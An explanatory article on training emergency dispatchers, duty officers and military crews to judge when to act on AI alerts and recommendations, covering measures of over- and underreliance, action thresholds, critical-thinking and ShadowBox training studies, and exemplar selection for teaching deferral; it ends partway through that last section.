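# Training operators to act on AI outputs during real events: classroom teaching, supported practice and live coaching

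## Acting on an AI output and how good use is measured

Emergency managers, clinicians, dispatchers and military crews increasingly receive alerts, scores and recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems during live events, and they often have only minutes to decide what to do about them. Training for that decision ranges from classroom teaching, through practice on simulated or past cases, to coaching by an experienced colleague during a real event. It draws on long-running research into how people use automation and take advice. The training aims to help people act on the system's output when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong. It is hard to tell whether a course has helped people do this, because the figures that organisations collect most readily, such as how often staff accept the system's advice, do not show whether staff are telling good advice from bad.

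Hamilton County 911, an emergency call centre in Tennessee, has software that detects keywords in live calls and alerts supervisors to critical incidents so that they can monitor the call as it happens, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025). Suppose a supervisor gets an alert because a caller has said "gun". The caller may be hiding from an armed man, or may be complaining about a neighbour with a nail gun. If the supervisor listens in, she can make sure that the call-taker enters the call promptly and sends the right units, but for those few minutes she is not watching the rest of the room. If she dismisses the alert and it was right, a call-taker may handle a shooting without help. It helps her to know how the software picks out words, but training also has to teach her to judge quickly, with other calls waiting, which alerts deserve her attention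 and what she can check before deciding.

Decisions of this kind are becoming more common in American 911 centres. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December 2026 that 42% of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appears to describe the same research, which it credits to APCO International, a professional association, and RapidSOS, a company that supplies technology to 911 centres. Its figure is presumably higher because "exploring" covers more activities. Even the 42% includes centres that are only evaluating a product, so the share in which a dispatcher weighs an AI output during an emergency is probably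 a good deal smaller.

AI tools can be introduced on non-emergency calls before they reach emergency ones, as in Snohomish County, Washington. An AI assistant named Ava has answered the county's non-emergency line since 2024 and has handled more than 220,000 calls. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that the centre is now helping the supplier pilot a second tool, Cora, which logs notes and addresses during real emergencies and offers the dispatcher guides and questions that fit the call. Cora does not replace the dispatch protocol, and the dispatcher decides what to ask.

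### The terms

An *AI output* is an alert, score, map, label or recommendation from an AI system. The *operator* is the person who receives the output during an event and must decide what to do about it. In Hamilton County that is the supervisor. *Ground truth* is what was actually the case (whether there was a gunman), and both the output and the operator's decision are scored against it.

*Calibrated use*, which researchers more often call appropriate reliance, means following an AI output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured it and uses a two-part definition: the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and acts accordingly. An operator can fail on either part. A dispatcher who correctly suspects that an alert is false, but responds because she expects blame for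 ignoring it, fails on the second.

*Overreliance* is acting on AI outputs that are wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring outputs that are right. Both terms describe behavior, whatever its cause. One possible cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. Experiments with clinicians have tried to measure its size. Raees and Papangelis list other causes of overreliance and underreliance. People may rely too much on a system because they believe it is generally superior to them or because they grow complacent. They may reject good advice because they are confident in their own ability or because they regard advice from an algorithm as inferior from the start.

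Training comes in two broad kinds. *System-focused training* teaches how the AI tool works and how to operate it, such as which screen holds the alert, what the colours mean and what data went into the model. *Decision-focused training* teaches which decisions the output bears on, when it is good enough to act on, and what to check first. It therefore needs some notion of an *action threshold*. When the probability that an output is true is above this threshold, acting on the output gives better results, on average, than not acting. Either kind of training can begin in a classroom. *Supported practice* is practice on simulated or real cases with help available, and *live coaching* is supported practice in which an experienced person guides the operator during a real event. *Fading* means the coach gradually withdraws help as the operator improves.

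Training people to use AI is easily confused with using AI to train people. A simulator in which a language model plays a distressed caller uses AI as a teaching tool, but the trainee may be learning skills that have nothing to do with AI. Surveys rarely make it easy to tell how much of each is happening. Mark43 (2025), which sells software to police and emergency services, surveyed American first responders and law enforcement and reported that many first responders (47%) were using AI for "training and simulation purposes". That figure doesn't measure how many of them had practised deciding whether an AI alert was true. An AI-driven simulator could teach this too, but only if it were deliberately designed to present trainees with right and wrong AI outputs and score what they do.

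### Four outcomes

In the simplest case, the output is either right or wrong and the operator either follows it or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses names for these outcomes from earlier research.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) |
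| Operator overrides it | Detrimental overriding (underreliance) | Corrective overriding |

An operator can follow an output without taking action. If the system rates a call as routine and the dispatcher treats it as routine, she has followed the output, even though she has sent nobody.

Suppose an AI system chooses between two options and is right in 80 of 100 cases. An operator follows 72 of the 80 right outputs and overrides 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two options, overriding a wrong output gives the right decision, so she makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. The centre would have got the same number by letting the system decide alone, because she corrected 8 of the system's errors but also overrode 8 of its right outputs.

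Now she takes a course that focuses on how AI systems fail. Afterwards she overrides 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, up from 8. But she has become warier of all outputs, and follows only 64 of the 80 right ones. Her score is 64 + 12 = 76. Her decisions have become worse overall, but an instructor who counted only the errors that trainees caught would call the course a success.

The general form makes the trade visible. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *f* the share of right outputs that the operator follows, and *v* the share of wrong outputs that she overrides. Then:

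score = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *v*

Before the course this comes to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and after it to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. With a system that is right 80% of the time, losing one percentage point on *f* cancels a gain of four points on *v*. This ratio rises with the system's accuracy, and at 95% it is 19 to 1. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives a rule that is easier to remember. The operator does better than the AI alone only if her corrective overrides outnumber her detrimental ones. Before the course she had 8 of each, and after it she had 12 corrective and 16 detrimental overrides.

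The table below adds two operators to the comparison, one who follows every output and one whose course taught her to tell good outputs from bad.

| Operator | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Agreement with the AI (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Before training | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
| After training that raised scepticism | 64 | 12 | 76 | 72 |
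| After training that raised discrimination | 76 | 12 | 88 | 84 |

The sceptical operator did learn to tell right outputs from wrong ones somewhat better. A common measure of this discrimination compares how often a person follows right outputs with how often she follows wrong ones. Before the course the rates were 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 points; afterwards they were 80% and 40%, a gap of 40. She still makes more mistakes overall, because she now overrides more of the right outputs, which are four times as common as wrong ones. A course can therefore make an operator much more sceptical without bringing her closer to calibrated use.

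This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, which is seldom true in an emergency. After the course, the sceptical operator makes 4 fewer overreliance errors (8 instead of 12) and 8 more underreliance errors (16 instead of 8). If following a wrong output does more than twice as much harm as overriding a right one, the course still reduced harm overall.

In Seattle, one kind of error may do far more harm than the other. The city's fire department has software that listens to all medical calls and suggests which callers don't need a rapid response and could go to a nurse line, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI now used on all Seattle 911 medical*. That article is a summary of local reporting made partly with AI tools, so it should be treated with caution. City officials say that dispatchers make the final decision. A dispatcher who wrongly overrides such a suggestion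 sends an ambulance the caller did not need, while one who wrongly follows it may leave a patient with a heart attack on the telephone. A trainer there might reasonably want dispatchers to override more suggestions than would maximise the number of correct decisions. The service should decide openly which error is worse before the course begins, and the trainer still needs all four counts to see what effect the course has had.

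Many outputs can be partly right or partly followed. A dispatcher can ask two of Cora's suggested questions and skip the third. A flood map may be right about one street and wrong about the next. In such cases, an operator who overrides a wrong output may still make a different mistake. The four outcomes still apply, but the assessor also has to check separately what the operator did instead.

### Trust and reliance

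Much of the research on people and AI has measured trust, an attitude defined as the belief that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, and an observer can record it by noting whether the operator followed the output. Raees and Papangelis stress that trust and reliance do not always match. A person may have to rely on a system they trust little, or may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever having assessed its advice.

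Trust is also a poor stand-in for calibrated use because even an operator whose trust is perfectly accurate can't tell from it which outputs are wrong. Suppose the operator in the example correctly believes that the system is right 80% of the time. That belief is the same for all 100 cases, so if she knows nothing else and both kinds of error are equally serious, her best policy is to follow every output, and she will be right in 80 cases. To do better, she needs information that varies from case to case and bears on whether the output is right, such as background noise on the line, a second caller's account, or a known weakness of the software with a certain kind of call.

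An experiment by Mishra and colleagues illustrates how easily people rely on such information when it has no bearing on correctness. They asked 240 people online to assess the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that used both photographs and technical specifications of each car. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the system's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group also received written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right in 75% of cases whether its two partial assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

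Participants who could see that the two assessments agreed followed the combined advice more often, whether or not it was right, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. The researchers had pre-registered a prediction that showing the partial assessments would increase appropriate reliance, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Explanations made decisions more accurate, but they too did so by making people follow the advice more often, and there was no sign that people got better at spotting errors. Judging used-car prices is very different from handling a 911 call, and the participants had no training or coach. The study is still relevant here because the researchers counted separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. Those counts showed that the richer display did not help people detect errors, whereas the overall acceptance rate would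 have suggested that it had simply persuaded them to use the advice.

### What the usual measures leave out

The agreement rate, the share of outputs that operators accept, is usually the easiest measure to obtain because software can log it automatically. However, it does not show whether the accepted outputs were correct. In the worked example, the operator before training and the operator with better discrimination both agree with the system in 84 of 100 cases, but the first makes 80 correct decisions and the second makes 88. A course that produced this improvement would leave the agreement rate unchanged. With 84% agreement, an operator could make as few as 64 correct decisions, if she follows all 20 wrong outputs and overrides 16 right ones, or as many as 96, if she follows all 80 right outputs and only 4 wrong ones.

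Hospitals use a similar measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the measures was the alert-to-action ratio, which relates the alerts staff received to the actions they took. The ratio helps show whether staff respond to the alerts at all, but by itself it cannot distinguish a ward that acts on the true alerts from one that acts on the same number at random. The evaluators also tracked deaths from sepsis, adjusted for how ill the patients were. This is closer to what a hospital cares about, but it depends on many things besides how staff handled the alerts.

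Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out correct, is a better measure than agreement because it requires ground truth. But as Mishra and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how the operator reached her score. The operator in the example, who starts with 80 correct decisions, could reach 84 in two ways. She could follow all 80 right outputs and override only 4 wrong ones, which raises the number of wrong outputs she accepts from 12 to 16. Or she could keep following 72 right outputs and override 12 wrong ones, which lowers that number to 8. Deferring more will leave her much worse off on a day when the system performs badly.

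Accuracy also needs a benchmark, and the natural one is the accuracy of the person or the system alone, whichever is higher. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Evaluators often leave this comparison out. Strong and colleagues found 67 studies of medical diagnosis that compared clinicians working alone with clinicians assisted by AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI performed by itself. The other 31 can show whether the AI helped the clinicians, but not whether the clinicians improved on the AI's own performance.

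Researchers still often measure trust by asking people about it. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 healthcare studies, of which 57 measured trust, 41 of them by self-report. They noted that 121 of the 140 studies reported results in a positive direction, but warned that relatively few had linked the collaboration to patient outcomes or measures of calibration. A trust questionnaire alone cannot show whether a rise in trust after a course is welcome or alarming, because it does not show whether staff had been ignoring a good system or deferring to a bad one.

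Course satisfaction is an even weaker measure of good use. On the form at the end of the day, a trainee rates the teaching, the pace and perhaps her own confidence. She has not faced a set of right and wrong outputs since the course ended, so the form contains no decisions to score. A quiz on how the system works has the same problem, although it may be a fair test of system-focused training.

To measure calibrated use, an assessor has to give operators a set of cases that includes both right and wrong outputs, establish the ground truth for each, and report *f* and *v* separately, along with how often the system was right. A stronger design also records the operator's judgement before she sees the output. Without that first judgement, the assessor cannot tell whether she followed the system or merely happened to agree with it. Recording it also lets the assessor count how often she gave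 up a wrong judgement for correct advice, and how often she held on to a right one against incorrect advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 took measurements in this sequence, but 20 also relied on novices and only 2 on people with experience of the field or of AI. The best-developed measures therefore come mostly from studies of people who do not do this work for a living. Asking for a first judgement is simple in a simulation but awkward during an emergency call, when the output may arrive before the dispatcher has formed a view.

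Ground truth is harder to establish in real events. If the Hamilton County supervisor dismisses an alert and the call ends quietly, nobody may ever check whether she was right. If she acts on it, the response may prevent the harm that would have proved the alert correct. Records from live operations will often contain more evidence about the outputs that operators followed than about those they overrode. To fill that gap, an evaluator has to review a sample of dismissed alerts afterwards.

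Only wrong outputs count towards *v*, and a good system produces few of them. The worked example has 20, which gives each measured rate a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a change in one operator from 8 overrides to 12 could easily be luck. To tell whether a particular operator has improved, a trainer needs many more wrong outputs than a normal week on shift will provide. To tell whether the course works, the trainer has to pool the results of many operators.

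## What decision-focused training covers

Suppose a county buys software that examines satellite images after an earthquake and flags buildings that look damaged. The supplier's half-day course teaches emergency staff how to open the map, what the red and green markers mean, what kind of model produces them and how accurate it was in tests. A month later there is an earthquake, and the duty officer sees a red marker on a nursing home with 60 residents. She can operate the software, but nobody has taught her whether a red marker is reason enough to put frail people on buses at night, whether she is the one who should order it, or what she could find out in the next twenty minutes to help her decide.

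The designer of a decision-focused course would start with the evacuation and work back to the map. The table compares the two syllabuses for this invented case.

| Question | System-focused course | Decision-focused course |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | How to open the map and read the markers | Whether to evacuate the nursing home tonight |
| Whose is it? | Who has a login | The duty officer decides, and the analyst who sees the marker must phone her |
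| By when? | How often the map refreshes | By 9 pm, because the bus drivers go off shift at 10 |
| With what options? | What each menu does | Evacuate, move residents to another wing, or leave them where they are |
| What does each error cost? | Usually nothing on this | Injuries during a needless move, against injuries if a damaged building gives way |
| Which checks fit the time? | How to zoom in on the image | Phone the night nurse about new cracks and jammed doors |
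| When is the output unreliable? | Type of model and overall accuracy | When the image is older than the last aftershock, or cloud covers the site |
| What if it is late or missing? | The number of the help desk | Treat the building as unassessed, and decide by 9 pm on reports from the site |

The duty officer needs some of the middle column too, since she has to open the map before she can act on it. Designers include a feature in a system-focused course because the software has it, but in a decision-focused course because some decision depends on it. Decision-focused courses therefore usually cover fewer features and spend more time on matters outside the software, such as bus drivers' shifts.

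Ownership is worth teaching, even if it looks obvious, because the analyst may assume that the duty officer has seen the marker, while the duty officer assumes that the analyst would ring if it mattered. The list of options matters too, because an officer who thinks she must either evacuate or do nothing may never consider moving the residents to a newer wing, which could be much safer than either.

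### When an output is good enough to act on

Once the county has compared the costs of the two errors, it can work out an action threshold. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly and *L* the cost of failing to act on a true case. *L* is the harm that action would have prevented, less what the action itself would have cost. If the probability that the building is damaged is *p*, then acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, because it is a mistake only when the building is sound. Not acting costs *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

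(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to put a price on an injury to use it. If a missed case is nine times as costly as a needless action, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If the two are equally costly, it is 50%.

The officer also needs to know *p*, which she cannot get from the accuracy figure in the supplier's course. Suppose that 5% of the county's buildings are damaged, and that the software catches 90% of the damaged ones and clears 90% of the sound ones. For 1,000 buildings, the counts are as follows.

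| | Damaged | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software is right about 900 of the 1,000 buildings, so the supplier can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But only 45 of the 140 flagged buildings (about 32%) are damaged. Most of the flags are wrong because sound buildings far outnumber damaged ones, and the software flags 10% of the sound ones by mistake.

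The officer can be right to respond differently to identical outputs. Suppose two buildings have red markers, each meaning a 32% probability of damage. One is an office block, and she has to decide whether to keep it closed the next day. A needless closure loses a day's work, and she judges that letting people into a damaged building would be nine times as bad. That puts the threshold at 10%, so she closes it. The other is the nursing home, where she thinks a needless evacuation could do as much harm as a missed one. The threshold there is 50%, so the marker alone does not justify an evacuation and she should check first.

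If all 140 flagged buildings were office blocks, she would close 95 of them needlessly. Each of those closures would count as overreliance, but closing every flagged block is still her best policy if the marker is her only information. That policy costs 140*C*, made up of 95*C* for the needless closures and 45*C* for the five damaged blocks that the software missed, whereas ignoring the flags would cost 450*C*. An instructor who criticised her for every closed building that proved sound would be teaching her to ignore the flags. The instructor has to judge her decisions by what she could have known at the time, and use the count of right and wrong outputs only to judge whether she can tell them apart.

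The 32% figure also varies by location. Close to the epicentre, where perhaps 30% of buildings are damaged, about 79% of flags would be true, and a flag alone would justify evacuating the nursing home. At the edge of the county, where 1% are damaged, only about 8% of flags would be true, too few to justify even closing an office block. Both figures assume that the software catches 90% of damaged buildings and clears 90% of undamaged ones everywhere. A trainee who has practised only on cases from the worst-hit streets may expect too many flags to be true in areas with less damage.

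Operators need to take similar care when an output is missing. A building the software has cleared has a 0.6% chance of being damaged, while one it has not yet assessed has a 5% chance. If missing a damaged building were 30 times as bad as closing a safe one, the threshold for closing a building would be about a 3% chance of damage, and the officer should close the unassessed building but leave the cleared one open. She could not tell them apart on a map that leaves both unmarked.

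### Which checks are worth making

The threshold is for choosing between acting and not acting, but the officer can often find out more first. Suppose she phones the nursing home, and the night nurse's answer about cracks and jammed doors is right 80% of the time, whether the building is damaged or sound. Suppose also that the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If the officer could make such a call for all 140 flagged buildings, she would hear of damage at 36 of the 45 damaged ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones. So when the nurse reports damage, the probability that the building is damaged rises to 36 in 55, or about 65%, and the officer should evacuate. When the nurse reports no damage, it falls to 9 in 85, or about 11%, and the residents can stay.

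Calling the caretaker of the office block would be equally informative but a waste of time, because whatever he answered, the probability of damage would stay above 10% and she would close the building anyway. A check is worth making only if at least one possible result would change the decision. It also has to draw on different evidence from the software's. If the software misread a shadow on the satellite image, the officer may misread it too when she checks the same image.

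The officer could send an engineer, who we assume is always right, to check the office block, but staff would be inside while she waited for him. Closing at once costs 0.68*C* on average, because 68% of flagged buildings are sound. Waiting costs an average of 0.32 × 9*C* × *d*, where *d* is the share of the harm that would happen before he arrives. Ignoring the engineer's own time, waiting is better only if *d* is below about 0.23. Trainers can teach without the algebra that when missing a case would do great harm, the officer should act first and check afterwards, unless the check is quick.

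A few extra seconds can make people more likely to challenge a wrong AI output. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds, and 67% of the time when they had 25. These percentages cover only wrong predictions, so they do not show whether extra time also led people to reject more of the right ones. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low, which will help only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

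Military trainers have a simpler rule for deciding whether to stop and think. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) describe teaching it to naval officers who had to decide whether an approaching aircraft meant to attack. Under this rule, which they call the quick test, an officer acts at once unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be costly, and something about the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't fit. The nursing home case meets all three conditions if it is still early in the evening, so the officer should think further.

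Cohen and colleagues would object to the arithmetic above. They argue that a commander can't picture or plan for an average such as "70% chance hostile". They also argue that combining conflicting evidence into one number hides the conflict, which may be a sign that one of the commander's assumptions is false. If the software reports severe damage and the nurse reports none, the officer might do better to ask whether the marker is on the right building than to settle on 11%.

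This is a good argument against expecting anyone to calculate probabilities during an earthquake, but a weaker one against calculating them beforehand. The county can work through the consequences of each decision in advance and give its officers simple rules, such as closing an office block on a red marker alone but evacuating a nursing home only if someone on site also reports damage. Officers then need practice noticing when a case doesn't fit the rules.

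### How trainers find the content

The software supplier is unlikely to know when the bus drivers finish work or what a night nurse can see from the corridor. Trainers gather this kind of content through *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, expect and decide as they work. In one common method, the *critical-decision interview*, the interviewer asks an experienced person to describe a difficult event she handled, then takes her back through it one decision at a time, asking what she noticed, what she thought was happening and what else she considered doing.

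Cohen and colleagues built their course on interviews of this kind with naval officers. They analysed nine incidents, from the Persian Gulf, the Gulf of Sidra and elsewhere, in which officers had to decide whether to engage a contact whose intent they did not know. Less experienced officers tended to stop thinking and get ready to shoot as soon as their ship was within the official range of the other side's weapons. More experienced officers judged how much time they had by considering the range at which this enemy had actually fired in the past, whether the night was moonless, and what the pilot would have to do before launching. They often found they had longer than the manual implied.

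The interviews also showed that less experienced officers tended not to check whether an aircraft was close enough to have detected the ship. An aircraft that leaves a hostile country, turns towards the ship and speeds up looks like an attacker, but if it is too far away to have detected the ship, it must have turned for another reason. Trainers could add checks like this directly to the syllabus because they are quick and can change the decision.

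When an AI tool is newly installed, interviews with experienced staff can supply only part of the training content. Staff can describe the decision, the deadline and the checks, but they have not yet seen the tool fail. The designer has to get the failure conditions from the supplier's test results or by running the tool on past local events where what happened is known. After about a year of use, the designer can interview staff again about outputs they were right or wrong to follow.

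### Teaching people to question an assessment

The naval course taught officers to test a first impression in four steps, abbreviated STEP. The officer builds a *story* of what should already have happened, and what should happen next, if the impression is correct. She *tests* the story against what she can see and tries to explain whatever doesn't fit. She then *evaluates* how far-fetched the explanations have become, and *plans* for the possibility that she is wrong.

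A real incident in the Gulf of Sidra shows how this works. An aircraft appeared on radar at close range, heading for an American ship, and did not answer the radio. After two miles it began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack, but to explain the circling he had to assume that the pilot's radar had broken. The captain thought the aircraft might be friendly, which meant assuming that its radio had broken and that the pilot was flying the identification pattern for returning aircraft very badly. He found this explanation more plausible, and he was right. He had also readied the ship's weapons in case he was wrong.

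The instructors used an exercise called the crystal ball to help officers find the weak points in a story. The trainee states a conclusion, and the instructor tells her that, according to an infallible crystal ball, it is false even though all the observations are true. The trainee has to explain how that could be. The instructor then rules out her explanation in the same way, and she has to find another. According to Cohen and colleagues, trainees began to look for exceptions without prompting after about half an hour.

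An instructor could adapt the exercise to AI outputs by telling trainees that the marker is red, the image is genuine and the nursing home is undamaged, then asking them to explain how. Builders might already have taken off part of the roof, or the software might have matched the image to the wrong address. Each explanation suggests something to ask the nurse. The instructor should also run the exercise on green markers, because otherwise trainees will only practise doubting alarms.

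Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. In the first study, at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, 40 officers received 90 minutes of training while 20 controls heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In a simulated scenario afterwards, the trained officers identified an average of 1.4 pieces of conflicting evidence at each pause, compared with 0.9 for the controls. The second study, at the Naval Postgraduate School, had 35 officers and no control group. The training and tests took place over two weeks. The average rose from 1.6 pieces before training to 2.6 after it.

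Noticing more evidence is useful only if it leads to better judgements, and the results for judgement were mixed. Each study tested officers on two scenarios, and their assessments improved on only one. In the first study, 77% of trained officers agreed with an expert's assessment on that scenario, compared with 43% of controls. In the second, agreement rose from 60% to 81%, but the improvement was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses. The only expert was the retired officer who had written the scenarios. The second study also had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the course rather than from more time on the simulator.

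Another reason for caution about the first study is that a course that simply made officers less ready to suspect an attack would have produced the same gain. In the scenario where accuracy improved, the approaching aircraft might have been on a search-and-rescue mission or using one as cover. The controls were more inclined to call it hostile, whereas the expert and most of the trained officers did not. Accuracy in the other scenario did not fall, which is some reassurance. Trained officers also did not become less confident in their assessments, which is a natural worry about a course that teaches people to doubt them.

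An Army trial is more informative on this point. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, gave 29 officers 90 minutes of similar training and compared them with 8 who had none. The officers read about an invasion of an island, rated how far they agreed with an assessment of the enemy's plans, then read new information and rated it again. The training countered a tendency to abandon the assessment too readily on some problems and a tendency to cling to it on others, which a general increase in scepticism could not have done. But the differences appeared only on selected problems, the control group was very small, and trained officers did not produce significantly more arguments or better ones overall.

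Later, better-controlled evidence comes from *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* (*Human Factors*, 2010). It describes two studies in which everyone did the same scenario exercises but only half received instruction in critical thinking, which separates the effect of the instruction from that of practice. In the first study, in a simplified training environment, the instructed group made better decisions both during training and on the test. In the second, in a realistic environment, they did better specifically on kinds of problems they had not practised. This matters for AI outputs because some failures will always be of a kind the course did not cover.

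None of these trials measured calibrated use of AI outputs. Cohen and colleagues did adapt the method for helicopter pilots who use computerised decision aids, as part of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme. The training drew on a model of trust in such aids that Cohen had developed with Parasuraman and others. It taught pilots to monitor how reliable the aid's conclusions were, and to vary how they worked with it according to their trust in it, the stakes and the time available. This is close to decision-focused training as defined here, but the 1998 chapter describing it gives no results.

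### Learning from experts who are not in the room

A course like this needs instructors who know the job well, but they are usually too busy working to teach. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised a method to get around this problem, later known as *ShadowBox*. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options, such as which action to take or which cue to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what they missed that the experts noticed. When the experts disagree, trainees also see the minority view.

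*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes Hintze's own trial with 29 recently promoted fire officers. All 29 worked through four scenarios in a day, but only 14 saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario, those 14 averaged 86.9 for agreement with the experts, while the other 15 averaged 73.6. Hintze did not adjust for the groups' initial performance, so some of the gap may have existed already.

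Klein and Borders then tested whether the method works without an instructor leading the discussion. Their scenarios, about dealing with civilians during military operations, drew on interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel. Over about three hours, 29 Marines who saw the expert panel's answers went from choosing its preferred option 46% of the time to 59%. Another 31 Marines who did the same exercises without seeing the answers finished at 44%. In a second evaluation, 30 Army lieutenants used a tablet version for an average of 47 minutes and their agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58%, but there was no comparison group.

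These are useful gains for so little time, but eight of the 29 Marines and 10 of the 30 lieutenants agreed with the experts less at the end than at the beginning. The comparison between the two groups of Marines is also weaker than the article's description of random assignment suggests, because everyone who saw the experts' answers came from Camp Lejeune, while the other group came from two bases. Both authors worked for companies connected with the method.

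A more basic difficulty is that the score measures agreement with a panel that the researchers chose. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and excluded five because their answers did not reflect the aim of winning civilians' trust. They had a reason, since the five had a lot of combat experience but little experience working cooperatively with civilians. But trainees therefore moved towards the views of three people selected for holding those views. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they do not know whether closer agreement leads to better performance on the job.

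Training on AI outputs could avoid part of this difficulty. If the cases come from past events, the trainer knows which buildings were damaged and can score trainees against that. The panel would still be useful for explaining what to look for. A county could have its best duty officers work through twenty old cases once and record their reasons, then use the cases and reasons to train every new recruit. Klein and Borders' method, ShadowBox, is attractive because it doesn't need a skilled instructor. They suspect that small-group exercises led by one teach more, but they have no data on this.

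### Does the operator need to understand the system?

One objection to building a course around decisions is that an operator who does not know how a system works cannot foresee how it will fail, and no syllabus can list every failure. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Someone who understood the system better might have noticed the problem sooner.

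Some experimental evidence also suggests that knowing how an aid works matters. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor showed people the algorithm behind a decision aid, as text or as a diagram, and found that this affected their reported trust in the aid and their performance on the task. This is a reason to treat system knowledge as more than background, although doing a task well does not show that someone can foresee a failure.

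The usual reply is that a failure condition belongs in a decision-focused course whenever it would change a decision. The duty officer needs to know that the software cannot detect damage that happened after the satellite passed over, because she should disregard a green marker if there has been an aftershock since, but she doesn't need to know how many layers the neural network has. The *Royal Majesty* case fits this reply fairly well. Comparing the ship's position with a source that did not depend on the automated system could have exposed the error even if nobody understood its cause, and the crew had a whole day to do it.

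I think the reply succeeds for known failures but only partly for unknown ones. Independent checks and the crystal ball exercise can catch failures that nobody predicted, but the exercise works only if the trainee can think of explanations. An officer who has no idea how the software gets from an image to a marker will quickly run out of them. Cohen and colleagues themselves stress that critical thinking has to build on knowledge of the field. So a decision-focused course probably needs to briefly explain where the output comes from, what information goes into it and how old that information may be, even when the designer can't name a decision that each fact would change.

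How much of this to include is an empirical question, and none of the studies cited here directly compared system-focused with decision-focused training. A fair comparison would train two groups of operators for the same number of hours, one on each syllabus, then test both on the same mix of right and wrong outputs. Some of the wrong outputs should come from failures that neither course mentioned, since the system-focused group ought to do better on those.

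## Laboratory experiments on teaching people when to rely on an AI

One way to teach people when to rely on an AI is to give them practice cases where it does well and others where it does badly, and to tell them after each one whether the AI was right. The cases need careful selection. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, ten random cases have a 60% chance of containing no errors, and a trainee who sees only those may conclude that the system never fails. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first worked out how to select the cases and, in a later study, how to describe in words what they have in common.

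### Selecting examples that reveal where an AI errs

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, began with a simple model of the learner. When she meets a new case, she recalls similar cases from training and does what worked there, either letting the AI answer or answering herself. If she recalls nothing similar, she falls back on her habit from before the training. Each example therefore guides her decisions on similar cases, and the best examples cover the cases where her old habit would lead her to choose wrongly.

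The selection works as follows.

1. Take a set of past cases with known answers. For each one, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. For each possible example, and each possible size of neighbourhood around it, calculate how many errors the learner would make across the whole set if she applied the example's lesson throughout that neighbourhood.
3. Keep the example and neighbourhood that reduce her errors most.
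4. Repeat, taking account of the examples already chosen, until there are as many as the trainee has time for.

In the strictest version, the algorithm accepts a neighbourhood only if the same action is best for every case in it. For that version, the researchers proved that choosing examples one at a time is nearly as good as finding the best possible set. Let *L*₀ be the learner's errors without teaching, *L* her errors after studying the chosen examples, and *L*\* her errors after studying the best possible set of the same size. Then

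*L*₀ − *L* ≥ (1 − 1/*e*) × (*L*₀ − *L*\*)

where 1 − 1/*e* is about 0.63. If the best set would cut her errors from 40 to 20 in 100, the chosen set will leave her with no more than about 27.

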